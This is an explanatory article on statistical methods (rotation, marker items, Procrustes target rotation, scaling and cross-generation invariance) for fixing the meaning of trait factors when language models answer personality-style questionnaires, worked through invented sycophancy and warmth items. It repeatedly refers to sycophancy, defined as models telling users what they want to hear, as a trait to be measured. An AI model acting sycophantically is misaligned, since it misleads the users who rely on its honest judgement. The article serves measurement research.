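# Marker items, target rotation and confirmatory models for fixing the meaning of AI trait factors

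## Why does a trait factor need to be tied to its name?

Factor analysis is a family of statistical methods that explain why answers to many questions vary together by assuming that a few unobserved dimensions, called factors, influence them. Psychologists developed it for tests of ability and personality, and researchers now also apply it to large language models. They give many models the same questionnaire, find groups of answers that rise and fall together, and name the dimension behind each group, using labels such as "deference", "caution" or "sycophancy" (the tendency to tell users what they want to hear).

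Factor analysis returns columns of numbers, and researchers choose the trait names for them. For any set of columns, infinitely many others fit the data equally well but suggest different traits. To say that one AI model is more sycophantic than another, and to mean the same thing by it when the next generation comes out, researchers have to tie the word to something beyond the fit of the factor model.

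### The data and the factor model

Factor analysis starts from a table with items as columns, but studies fill the rows differently. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, asked 25 language models to rate 240 statements about their own behaviour, 30 times each, and used the first 15 runs for the main factor analysis, which gave 375 rows. Because repeated runs of one model are not independent observations, Contreras weighted each row by 1/15, which brings the effective sample size back to 25. Plisiecki, Siudaj and colleagues (2026), in *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses*, used one row for each of 50 models, and their 45 columns held scores on whole questionnaires rather than single items.

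Rows can also be personas that a single model plays. *Too Nice to Tell the Truth* (2026) computed a sycophancy score for each persona within each of 13 models. The correlation between a persona's agreeableness and its sycophancy was .85 in OLMo 3 7B and −.29 in Yi 6B Chat. A factor drawn from a table of personas describes how one model's characters differ. It may not match a factor drawn from a table of models, which describes how models differ, even if both have the same name.

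For a single row, write x for the list of answers (as deviations from each item's average), f for the row's positions on the m factors, and e for whatever is specific to each item, including noise. The model is

x = Λf + e

where Λ is the table of loadings. A loading is the weight with which a factor enters the answer to an item: if an item loads .8 on sycophancy, a model one unit above average on that factor should score .8 higher on the item, other things equal. Nobody observes f. The analyst sees only how the answers vary together, and for that the model implies the covariance matrix

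Σ = ΛΦΛ′ + Ψ

Here Φ contains the variances and covariances of the factors, and Ψ is a diagonal matrix of item-specific variances. If the factors are uncorrelated and have variance 1, Φ is the identity matrix, and the covariance of two items is the sum of the products of their loadings.

### Turning the axes

For any invertible m × m matrix T, replacing Λ with ΛT and f with T⁻¹f leaves every predicted answer unchanged, because ΛT·T⁻¹f = Λf. Peeters (2019), in *Rotational Uniqueness Conditions Under Oblique Factor Correlation Metric*, writes out the same step for the covariances, where Φ becomes T⁻¹Φ(T′)⁻¹ and Σ stays the same. This change of the factor axes, which does not affect the fit, is called rotation. More data would not help to choose between the two versions, because they imply the same covariances in the whole population as well as in the sample.

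Suppose, as an invented example, that an analyst writes items 1 to 3 for sycophancy and items 4 to 6 for warmth, and that the two factors are uncorrelated with variance 1. Item 3 might be a statement about praising a user's draft before criticising it, which both a sycophantic model and a merely warm one would endorse. It therefore has a cross-loading (a loading on a factor other than the one it was written for) of .3 on warmth. The right-hand columns show the same loadings after rotating the axes by 30 degrees.

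| Item | Sycophancy | Warmth | First axis, turned | Second axis, turned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | .80 | 0 | .69 | .40 |
| 2 | .70 | 0 | .61 | .35 |
| 3 | .60 | .30 | .37 | .56 |
| 4 | 0 | .80 | −.40 | .69 |
| 5 | 0 | .70 | −.35 | .61 |
| 6 | 0 | .60 | −.30 | .52 |

In the original columns, the covariance of items 1 and 3 is .8 × .6 + 0 × .3 = .48. In the turned columns it is .69 × .37 + .40 × .56, which is again .48 up to rounding. The same holds for the other fourteen pairs.

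The rotated columns can also be interpreted. All six items load positively on the second axis, so an analyst who saw only that column could reasonably call it "eagerness to please". The first axis contrasts agreement with warmth, which suggests something like "cold flattery". Both names are defensible, but neither describes sycophancy as the item writer meant it. *Pairwise Target Rotation for Factor Models* (2024) notes more generally that different rotations can suggest different substantive meanings for the factors.

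Even the choice of items depends on the rotation. Contreras kept items that loaded at least .40 on one factor and less than .30 on every other. Applied to the six invented items, that rule keeps five in the original columns, where item 3 just fails, and none in the turned columns.

One could argue that the original columns are better because they contain so many zeros. Most rotation programs use this idea, which goes back to the psychologist L. L. Thurstone. Among all equivalent solutions, they choose the one in which each item depends on few factors. Liu, Wallin and colleagues (2022), in *Rotation to Sparse Loadings using L^p Losses and Related Inference Problems*, study a family of criteria for making this choice. The simplest picks the solution with the smallest sum of absolute loadings. That sum is 4.5 for the original columns and about 5.8 for the turned ones, so the criterion selects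 the original columns. The paper also proves that if every item truly loads on at most one factor, these criteria recover the true table, apart from the order and signs of the columns.

The proof depends on that condition, and item 3 already violates it. *An Overview of Analytic Rotation in Exploratory Factor Analysis* (Browne, 2001) describes a classic failure. Thurstone calculated 26 measures from the three dimensions of thirty imaginary boxes, then recovered those dimensions by rotating the axes by hand. Varimax and direct quartimin, two standard automatic methods, fail on the same data because most of the measures mix several dimensions. Browne notes that hand rotation could take weeks or months but let the analyst use background knowledge about the variables at every step, an opportunity that computerised rotation removed. Questionnaires for language models may well be closer to the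 box data than to a clean textbook case, since only 100 of Contreras's 240 items passed the loading rule. Even when a program finds the sparsest table, someone still has to decide which name each column gets.

### Counting what has to be fixed

The matrix T has m² free entries, as *Identifiability and Inference for Generalized Latent Factor Models* (2025) notes in its own symbols, so an analyst needs at least m² restrictions to get a single solution. Exploratory programs impose that many, chosen for mathematical convenience. *Pathophysiological Domains Underlying the Metabolic Syndrome* (2016), a medical application of factor analysis, calls these restrictions arbitrary, which is why a rotation normally follows.

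With m correlated factors, m of the m² restrictions set units, one for each factor, and the other m(m − 1) set directions, m − 1 for each factor. Five factors therefore need 25 restrictions, 20 of them for direction. Uncorrelated factors have less freedom because their axes must stay at right angles and turn together, which leaves only m(m − 1)/2 angles to set. Two uncorrelated factors have one such angle, which was set to 30 degrees in the six-item example, and five have ten.

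Researchers usually fix the factors' directions by specifying zeros in the loading table. For m correlated factors, Browne gives the minimum as m − 1 zeros per column, subject to a condition on where the zeros are. With two factors, a zero for item 1 on warmth helps to fix the warmth column only if item 1 loads on sycophancy, because an item that loads on neither factor would have a zero there under any rotation.

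A label such as "more sycophantic" needs a sign as well as a direction, because a line through the factor space can be followed either way. Peeters showed that a widely repeated set of conditions for a unique solution does not fix the sign. Even with enough zeros in place and all factor variances set to 1, one can still reverse the signs in any column of loadings, which leaves 2^m versions of a solution with m factors, or 32 for five factors. Requiring one chosen loading per factor to be positive removes this ambiguity. Liu and colleagues add that rotation criteria do not settle the order of the columns. Five factors can be ordered in 120 ways, so with the 32 sign choices, even a fully rotated solution has 3,840 equivalent forms.

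The signs of factors cause practical trouble in studies of language models. In Contreras's rotated solution, the items about refusing and being cautious were at the negative end of their factor, so the scale had to be reversed for a high score to mean high "guardedness". Otherwise, the models that described themselves as most cautious would have had the lowest guardedness scores. Plisiecki and colleagues report only the size of the correlations between their questionnaires and the main component they found (a component is similar to a factor), because the signs are arbitrary.

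The factor also needs a unit. The example gives sycophancy a variance of 1, so one unit is one standard deviation. An analyst could instead make item 1 a scaling item by fixing its loading at 1. The factor's variance then becomes .64, and the loadings of items 2 and 3 become .875 and .75. Fixing the loading at 1 also settles the factor's sign, since 1 is positive. The choice of unit hardly matters within one study, but it can matter a good deal when comparing two groups of models. If one group varies twice as much in sycophancy as the other, setting the variance to 1 in both erases the difference.

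### Measuring match and fit

Two kinds of number turn up constantly in this literature. They measure quite different things.

Tucker's congruence coefficient, φ, compares two columns of loadings. For columns a and b over the same items,

φ = Σaᵢbᵢ / √(Σaᵢ² · Σbᵢ²)

which is the cosine of the angle between them. It runs from −1 to 1, and reversing one column reverses its sign. Multiplying a whole column by a positive number changes nothing, so φ carries no information about units. By the benchmarks in *semanticfa* (2026), a paper on a software package for factor analysis, values from .85 to .94 indicate fair similarity, and above .95 one can treat two factors as equal. These lines are soft. *A Modified Tucker’s Congruence Coefficient for Factor Matching* describes the proposed cutoffs, which range from .80 to .95, as mostly rules of thumb. In the six-item example φ is .84 between the original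 sycophancy column and the first turned axis, and .89 between warmth and the second. So a 30-degree error, enough to turn "sycophancy" into "cold flattery", lands at or near what counts as fair similarity.

Fit indices ask how well the model reproduces the observed covariances. Both of the common ones start from χ², a measure of the discrepancy whose expected value equals the model's degrees of freedom (df) when the model is right. Goretzko, Siemund and Sterner (2023), in *Evaluating Model Fit of Measurement Models in Confirmatory Factor Analysis*, give the formulas. The root mean square error of approximation spreads the excess over the sample size N and the degrees of freedom:

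RMSEA = √[ max(χ² − df, 0) / ((N − 1) · df) ]

Zero is the best value. The comparative fit index sets the excess against that of a baseline model in which all items are unrelated:

CFI = 1 − max(χ² − df, 0) / max(χ²₀ − df₀, χ² − df, 0)

The subscript 0 marks the baseline, and 1 is the best value. Researchers often look for a CFI of about .95 or more and an RMSEA of about .06 or less. But Goretzko and colleagues warn that these cutoffs come from simulations of narrow conditions, and that poorly measured items can make a wrong model look acceptable.

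Neither index depends on rotation. The two versions of the six-item table have the same χ², and therefore the same RMSEA and CFI, so good fit is no evidence that an axis has the right name. φ also need not agree with these indices. Contreras found the same five factors in both halves of the runs, with φ at .957 or higher for each, while the CFI was .646 for a model with free cross-loadings and .528 for one without. The model with free cross-loadings had an RMSEA of .072, which looks much less alarming, partly because RMSEA divides by the degrees of freedom and a model of 100 items has thousands of them. Contreras bases the claim of replication on φ. That seems fair, but both halves came from the same 25 AI models, so the high φ mostly shows that those models answer consistently, and it would be just as high if all five factors had the wrong names.

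### Four ways to tie the name

Analysts have four main strategies, which differ in how much they specify before seeing the answers. The one that specifies the least is to choose marker items, which are assumed to reflect only one named factor, and use them to fix that factor's direction. In target rotation, the analyst specifies more by writing a table of expected loadings, then rotates the estimated axes to match it as closely as possible. *Robust oblique Target-rotation for small samples* (Beauducel and Hilger, 2023) points out that this rotation does not affect model fit. Exploratory structural equation modelling (ESEM) also estimates all the cross-loadings and rotates them, but within a larger model that provides statistical tests and comparisons between groups. Confirmatory factor analysis (CFA) specifies the most, because the analyst fixes chosen loadings in advance, usually setting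 every cross-loading to zero, and tests whether the data are compatible with those values.

In the six-item example with correlated factors, two well-placed zeros are enough to set the directions, but a standard confirmatory model imposes six. The four extra zeros are claims about the items that the data can contradict, and the one for item 3 is false. Psychologists routinely make such claims. Goretzko and colleagues examined 1,011 confirmatory models published in the journal *Psychological Assessment* between 2015 and 2020, and 91.3% allowed no cross-loadings.

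## How do marker items fix a factor's direction and unit?

A marker item fixes a factor's direction through the zeros in the item's row of the loading table, while a scaling item fixes the factor's unit through its loading of 1. Much of the statistical literature also calls scaling items markers, so the two are easy to confuse. One item can serve both purposes, but it can also serve one well and the other badly. In the six-item example, setting item 1's warmth loading to zero fixes the direction of the sycophancy factor but not its unit. The unit comes from fixing item 3's sycophancy loading at 1, which on its own would leave the direction open.

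### Direction comes from zeros

A pure sycophancy marker has a loading of zero on every other factor, so everything it shares with the other items is due to sycophancy. An analyst who trusts the marker can therefore rotate the sycophancy axis until it runs through that item. With m factors and one marker for each, every marker supplies m − 1 zero loadings, for a total of m(m − 1). This is exactly the number of constraints needed to fix the directions of correlated factors.

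The statistician Karl Jöreskog worked out the general method in *A General Approach to Confirmatory Maximum Likelihood Factor Analysis* (1967). The analyst can fix any loadings at any values and estimate the rest. If the fixed values are well chosen, they define the factors, and no later rotation is needed. Fixing only as many loadings at zero as this requires leaves the model's fit unchanged, as rotation does.

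The fixed zeros must also be in the right places. Peeters gives the condition, which also goes back to Jöreskog. For each column of the loading table, the rows with a fixed zero in that column must form a block of rank m − 1 after the column itself is deleted. This means that the block contains m − 1 rows of which none is a weighted sum of the others. In a five-factor model, the zeros in the warmth column come from the markers of the other four factors. If each of those markers loads on its own factor and no other, each row has a single non-zero entry, each in a different column, and the condition holds. It fails if the analyst uses two sycophancy markers and none for caution, because the two sycophancy rows are then proportional. Peeters advises putting the sign restriction on a loading one expects to be large, so the marker's loading on its own factor is the natural place for it.

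When nobody knows in advance which items are pure, markers can be chosen from the data. Jöreskog (1978), in *Structural Analysis of Covariance and Correlation Matrices*, did this for a well-known set of 24 psychological tests with four factors, calling the markers reference variables. After a varimax rotation, he took the test with the largest loading on each factor: Word Meaning, Addition, Visual Perception and Object-Number. He then rotated the axes again so that each of these tests loaded on only one factor, which gave the required 12 zeros. The fit stayed the same (χ² = 246.36 on 186 degrees of freedom), but he could now compute standard errors for the other loadings. For ordinary rotated solutions, this took too much computing to be practical in 1978. Forty-five of those loadings did not differ significantly from zero, and setting them to zero did not significantly worsen the fit (χ²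 rose by 55.06 for 45 degrees of freedom).

Jöreskog named the four factors (verbal reasoning, speed, spatial visualisation and memory) only at the end, from the tests that still had loadings. The markers could not have supplied those names, because varimax had picked the markers. Another remark in the same paper is more useful to an analyst who wants to tie "sycophancy" to something outside the rotation. Jöreskog observes that most studies combine variables of known and unknown composition, and that researchers should choose the known ones with great care because they rely on them to find out what the others contain.

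### What an impure marker does

The true factors in the six-item example are uncorrelated. An analyst who knows this has only one angle to set. Using item 1 as the sycophancy marker means requiring it to load zero on warmth. The original axes meet this requirement, so the analyst recovers them exactly. The analyst also recovers them if the factors are allowed to correlate and item 4 is added as a warmth marker, and the estimated correlation is then 0.

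Suppose the analyst now chooses item 3, the statement about praising a draft before criticising it, as the sycophancy marker. Its true loadings are .60 on sycophancy and .30 on warmth. For its warmth loading to become zero, the sycophancy axis must turn 26.6 degrees towards warmth (the angle whose tangent is .30/.60). The warmth axis turns with it if the factors must stay uncorrelated, but stays where it was if they may correlate and item 4 marks warmth.

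| Item | Sycophancy, uncorrelated factors | Warmth, uncorrelated factors | Sycophancy, correlated factors | Warmth, correlated factors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | .72 | −.36 | .89 | −.40 |
| 2 | .63 | −.31 | .78 | −.35 |
| 3 | .67 | 0 | .67 | 0 |
| 4 | .36 | .72 | 0 | .80 |
| 5 | .31 | .63 | 0 | .70 |
| 6 | .27 | .54 | 0 | .60 |

Both solutions fit perfectly. In the correlated one, the two factors correlate .45 although the true correlation is 0, so a researcher could report that sycophantic models tend to be warm when that correlation comes entirely from the choice of marker. The factor labelled "sycophancy" equals .89 times true sycophancy plus .45 times warmth, so a model with average sycophancy and warmth one standard deviation above average will score .45 on it.

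This change is easy to miss in the loading table. The sycophancy column in the correlated solution is the original column multiplied by 1.12, so Tucker's φ between the two is exactly 1, even though the factor has changed. The warmth column looks different, with a new loading of −.40 for item 1 and a φ of only .89, although the warmth factor is the same as before. This happens because the table describes each item as a weighted sum of the factors. The sycophancy factor now includes some warmth, so the warmth column has to subtract it from every item that loads on sycophancy. An analyst who compares only columns with the same label would suspect the warmth factor and miss the change in the sycophancy factor.

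The size of the error depends on the ratio of the marker's cross-loading to its main loading. Here the ratio is one half, so every item's warmth loading falls by half of its sycophancy loading. A marker that loads .80 on sycophancy and .10 on warmth would turn the axis by only 7 degrees. In a small sample, however, even a marker that is pure in the population can turn the axis. With 25 language models, the standard error of a correlation near zero is about .2, and loadings are unlikely to be much more precise. If a pure marker loads .80 on sycophancy and sampling error gives it an apparent cross-loading of .20, the axis turns by 14 degrees.

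Using several markers per factor reduces both problems. Suppose the analyst minimizes the sum of the squared warmth loadings of items 1, 2 and 3, instead of requiring item 3's loading to be exactly zero. The axis then turns by about 7 degrees, because the two pure items outweigh the impure one. Rotation to a partially specified target applies the same criterion to a whole table of loadings. Extra markers only help with errors that differ between markers. If all three statements described praise, they would all lean towards warmth, and so would the resulting axis.

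### Three ways to set the unit

*Scaling and identifying latent variables*, an online worked reconstruction of a 2006 article by Little, Slegers and Card, compares three common ways to set a factor's scale. These are fixing the factor's variance at 1, using a scaling item, and effects coding, which requires the loadings of the factor's items to average 1. All three give identical fit in the example data, in which 380 seventh-grade and 379 eighth-grade pupils rated their positive and negative feelings.

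Effects coding divides the three sycophancy loadings (.80, .70 and .60) by their average, which gives loadings of 1.14, 1 and .86 and a factor variance of .49. With item 3 as the scaling item instead, the same factor has loadings of 1.33, 1.17 and 1 and a variance of .36.

A researcher who checks whether two loadings are equal is testing a different hypothesis depending on how the factor's unit was fixed. *Explaining Constraint Interaction* (Klößner and Klopp, 2018) shows what an estimated loading represents under each method. With the factor's variance fixed at 1, it is the true loading times the factor's standard deviation. With a scaling item, it is the item's true loading divided by the scaling item's, and with effects coding it is the true loading divided by the average true loading.

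Klößner and Klopp's first example has two factors with two items each and 200 observations. The hypothesis is that the second items of the two factors load equally strongly. When scaling items set the factors' units, both estimates are .625, and requiring them to be equal does not change χ². When the factor variances are fixed at 1 instead, the estimates are 2.12 and .87, and the same requirement raises χ² by 14.09 for one degree of freedom, so equality is clearly rejected. Klößner and Klopp prove that no way of setting the units can test the original hypothesis, because one set of true values with equal loadings and another with unequal loadings imply the same covariances.

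Ratings add a complication because a language model answering on a five-point scale can give only whole numbers. In *Identification and Scaling of Latent Variables in Ordinal Factor Analysis*, Merkle, Winter and Fitzsimmons (2025) propose "integer constraints", which centre the factor around the response scale. A position on the factor can then be read roughly as an average rating, which is easier to explain than a standard deviation in a particular pool of models.

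### When the scaling item changes between groups

Suppose item 1's loading falls from .80 to .40 in a newer generation of language models and nothing else changes. This could happen if developers trained the models to answer that kind of statement in a standard way. The table shows what an analyst would see after setting the unit separately in each generation.

| Unit set by | Loadings of items 1, 2, 3: older models | Variance: older | Loadings of items 1, 2, 3: newer models | Variance: newer |
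|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factor variance of 1 | .80, .70, .60 | 1 | .40, .70, .60 | 1 |
| Item 1 | 1, .88, .75 | .64 | 1, 1.75, 1.50 | .16 |
| Item 3 | 1.33, 1.17, 1 | .36 | .67, 1.17, 1 | .36 |
| Effects coding | 1.14, 1, .86 | .49 | .71, 1.24, 1.06 | .32 |

When item 1 is the scaling item, its loading is fixed at 1, so it looks constant even though it is the only loading that changed. The loadings of items 2 and 3 appear to have doubled, and the variance of sycophancy among models appears to have shrunk to a quarter. Lecture slides from the University of Toronto show why this happens. Fixing item 1's loading at 1 replaces the factor F with λ₁F and every other loading λⱼ with λⱼ/λ₁, so any change in λ₁ alters all the other loadings and the factor's variance.

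The same problem affects average levels. The scaling-item method usually also fixes that item's intercept (its expected score when the factor is zero) at 0. If a developer's newer models score half a point lower on item 1 alone, for reasons unrelated to sycophancy, the developer appears to have reduced average sycophancy by half a point, and the intercepts of the other items appear to rise to compensate.

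In Klößner and Klopp's second example, the same four items measure one factor on two occasions, and the test of whether item 2's loading stayed the same depends on how the factor is scaled. Requiring the loading to be equal on both occasions raises χ² by 145.54 if item 1 is the scaling item, 26.66 with effects coding, 5.58 with factor variances of 1, 2.72 if item 4 is the scaling item, and 0 if item 3 is. The two extremes arise because the example's covariances make item 2's loading five times item 1's on the first occasion and equal to it on the second, but 1.25 times item 3's on both.

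Restrictions on direction can also stop being harmless. Suppose the six items from before have the same loadings in both generations, but sycophancy has a standard deviation of 2 among newer models. With item 1 as marker, the factors are uncorrelated in both generations. With item 3 as marker, the rotated axes are uncorrelated among older models but correlate −.51 among newer ones. Requiring uncorrelated factors does not worsen fit in either generation alone, whichever marker the analyst uses. If the loadings must also match across generations, however, the requirement holds with item 1 as marker but not with item 3.

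The usual advice is to scale the factor by the item that best represents it. This favours an item with a large loading, which is sensible because dividing by a small, uncertain loading makes every other loading uncertain. But a loading that is large in one generation may change in the next. Effects coding uses all the items to set the unit, so the scale depends less on any one of them. In the table, this reduces the apparent increase in items 2 and 3 from 100% to 24%, which makes the error smaller but harder to notice.

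A better arrangement sets a factor's unit in one generation only and uses loadings that are equal across generations to put the other on the same scale. The reference-group method in *Scaling and identifying latent variables* does this by fixing the factor's variance at 1 and its mean at 0 in the first group and estimating both in the second. The choice of scaling item then no longer affects fit, because switching items multiplies all of a factor's loadings by the same constant in both groups.

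The analyst still has to decide which loadings are equal across generations. A single item can't show this, because setting one loading per factor equal only transfers the unit and leaves nothing to test. Comparing pairs of items does provide evidence. In the invented data, the ratio of item 2's loading to item 3's is 1.17 in both generations, while item 1's loading has changed relative to both. Tests of invariance build on comparisons like this and would suggest here that item 1 changed, although the data can't rule out that items 2 and 3 changed by the same proportion and item 1 stayed the same.

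### Choosing a marker for sycophancy

Researchers choose markers by judging what the items are about, by looking at loadings in earlier data, or both. The best-known human precedent is Lewis Goldberg's 1992 list of 100 adjectives for the Big Five personality factors, with twenty adjectives per factor so that no factor's position depends on a single word. The list drew on decades of studies of how people describe one another, and nothing comparable exists yet for language models.

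Judging content is the easier part, but the results of Contreras suggest that it is not enough. The questionnaire started with 12 candidate dimensions of 20 rating items each, and items that could plausibly belong to more than one dimension were revised in a review before the study. In the answers of the 25 models, the items still regrouped into five factors. The largest, "responsiveness", included items from 11 of the 12 dimensions, and none of the five was a sycophancy factor. An item written for sycophancy is therefore only a candidate marker until loadings from other models support it.

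One published sycophancy item describes a user who shares an opinion the model disagrees with, and continues: "I tend to express agreement rather than voice my objection." This is in some respects a good candidate for a marker. The agreement goes against the model's own view, which separates sycophancy from honest agreement, and the wording does not mention tone. The questionnaire's warmth items cover behaviors such as showing enthusiasm for the user's topic, which a model can do while disagreeing.

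The sycophancy item probably measures at least two things besides sycophancy. A model may reject the statement because it is outspoken in general, so the item also reflects boldness. The statement also assumes that the model has opinions. Another item in the same questionnaire says that the model often points out that, as an AI, it has no personal preferences, and a model that agrees with that might reject the sycophancy item for the same reason. A statement about facts would avoid this assumption, for example (an invented wording) "When a user insists that my correct answer is wrong, I tend to change it." Agreement with that statement might also reflect low confidence, so a set of markers should combine statements with different weaknesses.

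A marker item's purity can also conflict with its need to vary across models. Contreras avoided asking models to admit that they do something "unnecessarily", because models uniformly disagree with such items, and preferred wordings about thresholds, such as "I decline requests that others might consider acceptable." Sycophancy is harder to word neutrally than caution, because a more precise description makes it more obviously a fault. If nearly every model denies the fault, the item hardly varies and will be a poor scaling item, however pure its content. Item 3 softens the wording by replacing flattery with praise before criticism, which restores the variation but means the item also measures warmth.

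## How does rotation to a target work?

Marker items make a factor's meaning depend on a few statements, and every statement about sycophancy is open to some doubt. Target rotation uses the whole questionnaire. The analyst writes a table of expected loadings, called the target matrix, and a program rotates the estimated axes until the loadings match the table as closely as possible. Psychometricians call this Procrustes rotation, after the robber in Greek myth who stretched or cut his guests to fit his bed, because enough rotation can make even unrelated loadings resemble a target.

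### The orthogonal Procrustes problem

Let A be the table of unrotated loadings and B a target of the same size. If the factors have to stay uncorrelated, the task is to find the matrix T that solves

minimise ‖AT − B‖² subject to T′T = I

The double bars stand for the sum of all squared entries, and the condition T′T = I keeps the axes at right angles. The usual solution, which Beauducel and Hilger take from a 1966 paper by Peter Schönemann, needs no trial and error. It starts from the small m × m matrix A′B, whose singular value decomposition is UDV′, where U and V are orthogonal matrices and D is diagonal with no negative entries. The solution is then T = UV′.

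The proof starts by expanding the criterion into ‖AT‖² + ‖B‖² − 2 tr(T′A′B), where tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. Because T is orthogonal, ‖AT‖² equals ‖A‖², and B is fixed, so minimizing the criterion means maximizing tr(T′A′B). Substituting UDV′ for A′B turns this trace into tr(ZD), where Z = V′T′U. This is the sum of the diagonal entries of D, each multiplied by the matching diagonal entry of Z. Z is also orthogonal, so none of its entries can exceed 1. The sum is therefore largest when Z is the identity matrix, which happens when T = UV′.

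Suppose an analyst has the turned columns of the six-item example, which suggested "cold flattery" and "eagerness to please". The target has ones for items 1 to 3 on sycophancy and items 4 to 6 on warmth, and zeros elsewhere. A′B then has the rows (1.67, −1.05) and (1.31, 1.82). With two factors, UV′ is a turn through a single angle, whose tangent here is (1.31 + 1.05)/(1.67 + 1.82), or .68. The axes turn by 34.1 degrees. Thirty of those degrees undo the original turn, and the other 4.1 move the sycophancy axis past its true position towards warmth.

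Item 3 causes the overshoot. Its true warmth loading is .30, but the target has a zero there, so the rotation reduces the loading to .26. Doing so moves the five loadings that are truly zero to between .04 and .06 in size. The target's 1s are also wrong, since no item loads 1, but they add little error. Multiplying the whole target by a constant would not change T, and replacing the 1s with the exact true loadings would only reduce the error from 4.1 degrees to 3.5.

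### Correlated factors

When the factors may correlate, T no longer has to be orthogonal, but each rotated factor must still have a variance of 1. The correlations between factors are the off-diagonal entries of T⁻¹(T′)⁻¹. An early method by Hurley and Cattell (1962) first regresses the target on the loadings, which gives T = (A′A)⁻¹A′B. This would be the closest match to the target if T were unrestricted. The method then rescales the columns of T to give the factors unit variance.

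With the full target of ones and zeros, this method turns the sycophancy axis 6.9 degrees towards warmth. This is further than before because the axes no longer have to turn together; when they did, the three pure warmth items limited how far both could turn. The warmth axis turns only 1.2 degrees in the same direction, away from sycophancy, which leaves 84.3 degrees between the two. The factors therefore correlate .10, although the true correlation is zero.

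### Leaving entries open

An analyst who suspects that item 3 also measures warmth does not have to guess how much. In a partially specified target, some entries are left open, and only the others count towards the criterion. Moore, Reise and colleagues (2015), in *Iteration of Partially Specified Target Matrices*, write it as

f = Σⱼ Σᵢ∈Iⱼ (λᵢⱼ − bᵢⱼ)²

where λᵢⱼ is the rotated loading of item i on factor j, bᵢⱼ is its target value, and Iⱼ is the set of items with a specified entry in column j. The idea goes back to Ledyard Tucker in 1944. Michael Browne published algorithms for uncorrelated and correlated factors in 1972.

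The singular value decomposition no longer solves the problem, because rotation can now move part of a loading into an open cell, where it isn't counted. The sum of the squared loadings in the specified cells therefore changes with T. Programs instead start from some rotation and improve it in small steps, and trying several starting points is sensible.

In the six-item example, the analyst specifies zeros for items 1 and 2 on warmth and for items 4 to 6 on sycophancy, and leaves the other seven entries open. The five specified loadings are all exactly zero only on the original axes, so the rotation recovers those axes exactly.

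| Target | Turn of sycophancy axis, uncorrelated factors | Turn of sycophancy axis, correlated factors | Factor correlation, if free |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ones and zeros everywhere | 4.1° | 6.9° | .10 |
| Zeros only, including item 3 on warmth | 3.6° | 6.9° | .11 |
| Zeros only, with item 3 on warmth left open | 0° | 0° | 0 |

By comparison, using item 3 as the sycophancy marker turned the axis by 26.6 degrees.

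Researchers are also commonly advised to specify only zeros. *Awareness Is Bliss*, a paper about how a tendency to agree with every statement affects factor analysis, explains that this is because researchers rarely know the non-zero loadings before they estimate the model. It adds that rotation seems robust to wrong non-zero targets, but that the effect of setting a zero target for a loading that isn't zero is less clear. In the example, the wrong zero causes almost all of the error.

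When m factors are allowed to correlate, a target with only m − 1 well-placed zeros per column is equivalent to a set of marker items, because the rotation can satisfy every zero exactly. Adding more zeros makes the solution a compromise between items, as using several markers per factor does. Zeros don't determine a factor's sign, so the analyst still has to choose each sign separately or specify some positive entries in the target.

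### Theory, earlier solutions and refinement

The simplest source for a target is the questionnaire's design. The target gives each item an open entry for the dimension it was written for and zeros elsewhere. This approach requires as many factors as dimensions, so Contreras's plan with 12 dimensions would not provide a target for the five factors that appeared.

Using an earlier solution as the target avoids this mismatch. An analyst can rotate the factors from one generation of language models, then use the resulting loadings as the target for the next. A full target of this kind also carries over the order and signs of the columns, along with any mistakes. If the older "sycophancy" factor included some warmth, the rotation will reproduce that mixture as closely as it can.

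Browne suggested changing the target after seeing the first result and rotating again until the investigator is satisfied. Moore and colleagues automated this. Their program starts from a standard rotation and makes a target from it, with zeros for the loadings below a cutoff and the other entries left unspecified. It then rotates to that target, makes a new target from the result, and repeats these steps until the target no longer changes.

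They tested the procedure on simulated data with 20 items, four factors, and an expected 4, 12 or 24 cross-loadings of .25. With 24 cross-loadings and 1,000 respondents, it reduced the median error in the loadings from .073 under quartimin, a standard automatic rotation, to .031. With 4 cross-loadings and 250 respondents, it reduced the error only from .072 to .071. Repeated refinement helps most when many items load on more than one factor and the sample is large. Studies of 25 or 50 language models may have such items, but their samples are small.

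Refinement can also change what a factor means. Moore and colleagues applied it to ratings of 1,000 people on 19 items about alexithymia, or difficulty recognising and expressing emotions. The starting target followed the theory, with factors for being distant, uninsightful, humorless and rigid. In two rounds, the program opened extra entries in the target for six items. One of them, "Understands his or her needs very well", was written for the uninsightful factor but ended up loading more strongly on distant. Its loading on distant rose from .37 to .45, while its loading on uninsightful went from .38 to .37.

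All six items written for the uninsightful factor gained between .08 and .15 on distant. Before refinement, three of them loaded positively on distant and three negatively, and the rotation balanced these loadings against each other because the target was zero for all six. Once the refinement left the entries for the positive loadings unspecified, the rotation pulled only the negative ones towards zero. As in the example of the impure marker, this change in one column suggests that another factor has shifted. The uninsightful factor now shares less with distant than it did under the original target.

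Lorenzo-Seva and Ferrando (2019), in *Unrestricted factor analysis of multidimensional test items*, replace the analyst's cutoff with one computed from the data. They rescale each item's loadings so that their squares sum to 1, then set each column's threshold at the mean of its squared entries plus a quarter of their standard deviation. The analyst can let the program only open zeros, only turn open entries into zeros, or do both, which they call complete refinement. Only opening zeros stays closest to the theory, because the program can add cross-loadings but cannot remove the loading an item was written to have.

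One example uses a personality questionnaire that 4,085 people answered. The program made eight changes to the target. It allowed the item "I feel curious about the world around me", written to measure openness, to also load on amiability and social desirability (a tendency to present oneself well).

Because these changes are based on the data, they can also reflect chance patterns in the sample. Lorenzo-Seva and Ferrando recommend splitting the sample, refining the target in one half, and using it unchanged in the other. Complete refinement needed about 80 respondents for the two halves to agree closely when the factors explained most of each item's variance, and about 390 when they explained little. Agreement between the halves shows that the result is consistent, but it could still be inaccurate.

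### Targets built from item wording

The wording of the items is another possible source. An embedding model converts each sentence into a list of numbers, and sentences with similar meanings get similar lists. *Pairwise Target Rotation for Factor Models* uses these similarities without turning them into expected loadings. For two standardised items i and j, it defines the similarity of their loadings as

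Dᵢⱼ = 1 − √[½ Σₖ (λᵢₖ² − λⱼₖ²)²]

The method chooses the rotation for which pairs with similar wording also have similar loadings. In the six-item example, D between item 1 (sycophancy) and item 4 (warmth) is .36 on the original axes and .68 after the 30-degree turn. An embedding model that placed the two statements far apart would therefore favour the original axes. The formula uses squared loadings, so it cannot determine the signs of the loadings.

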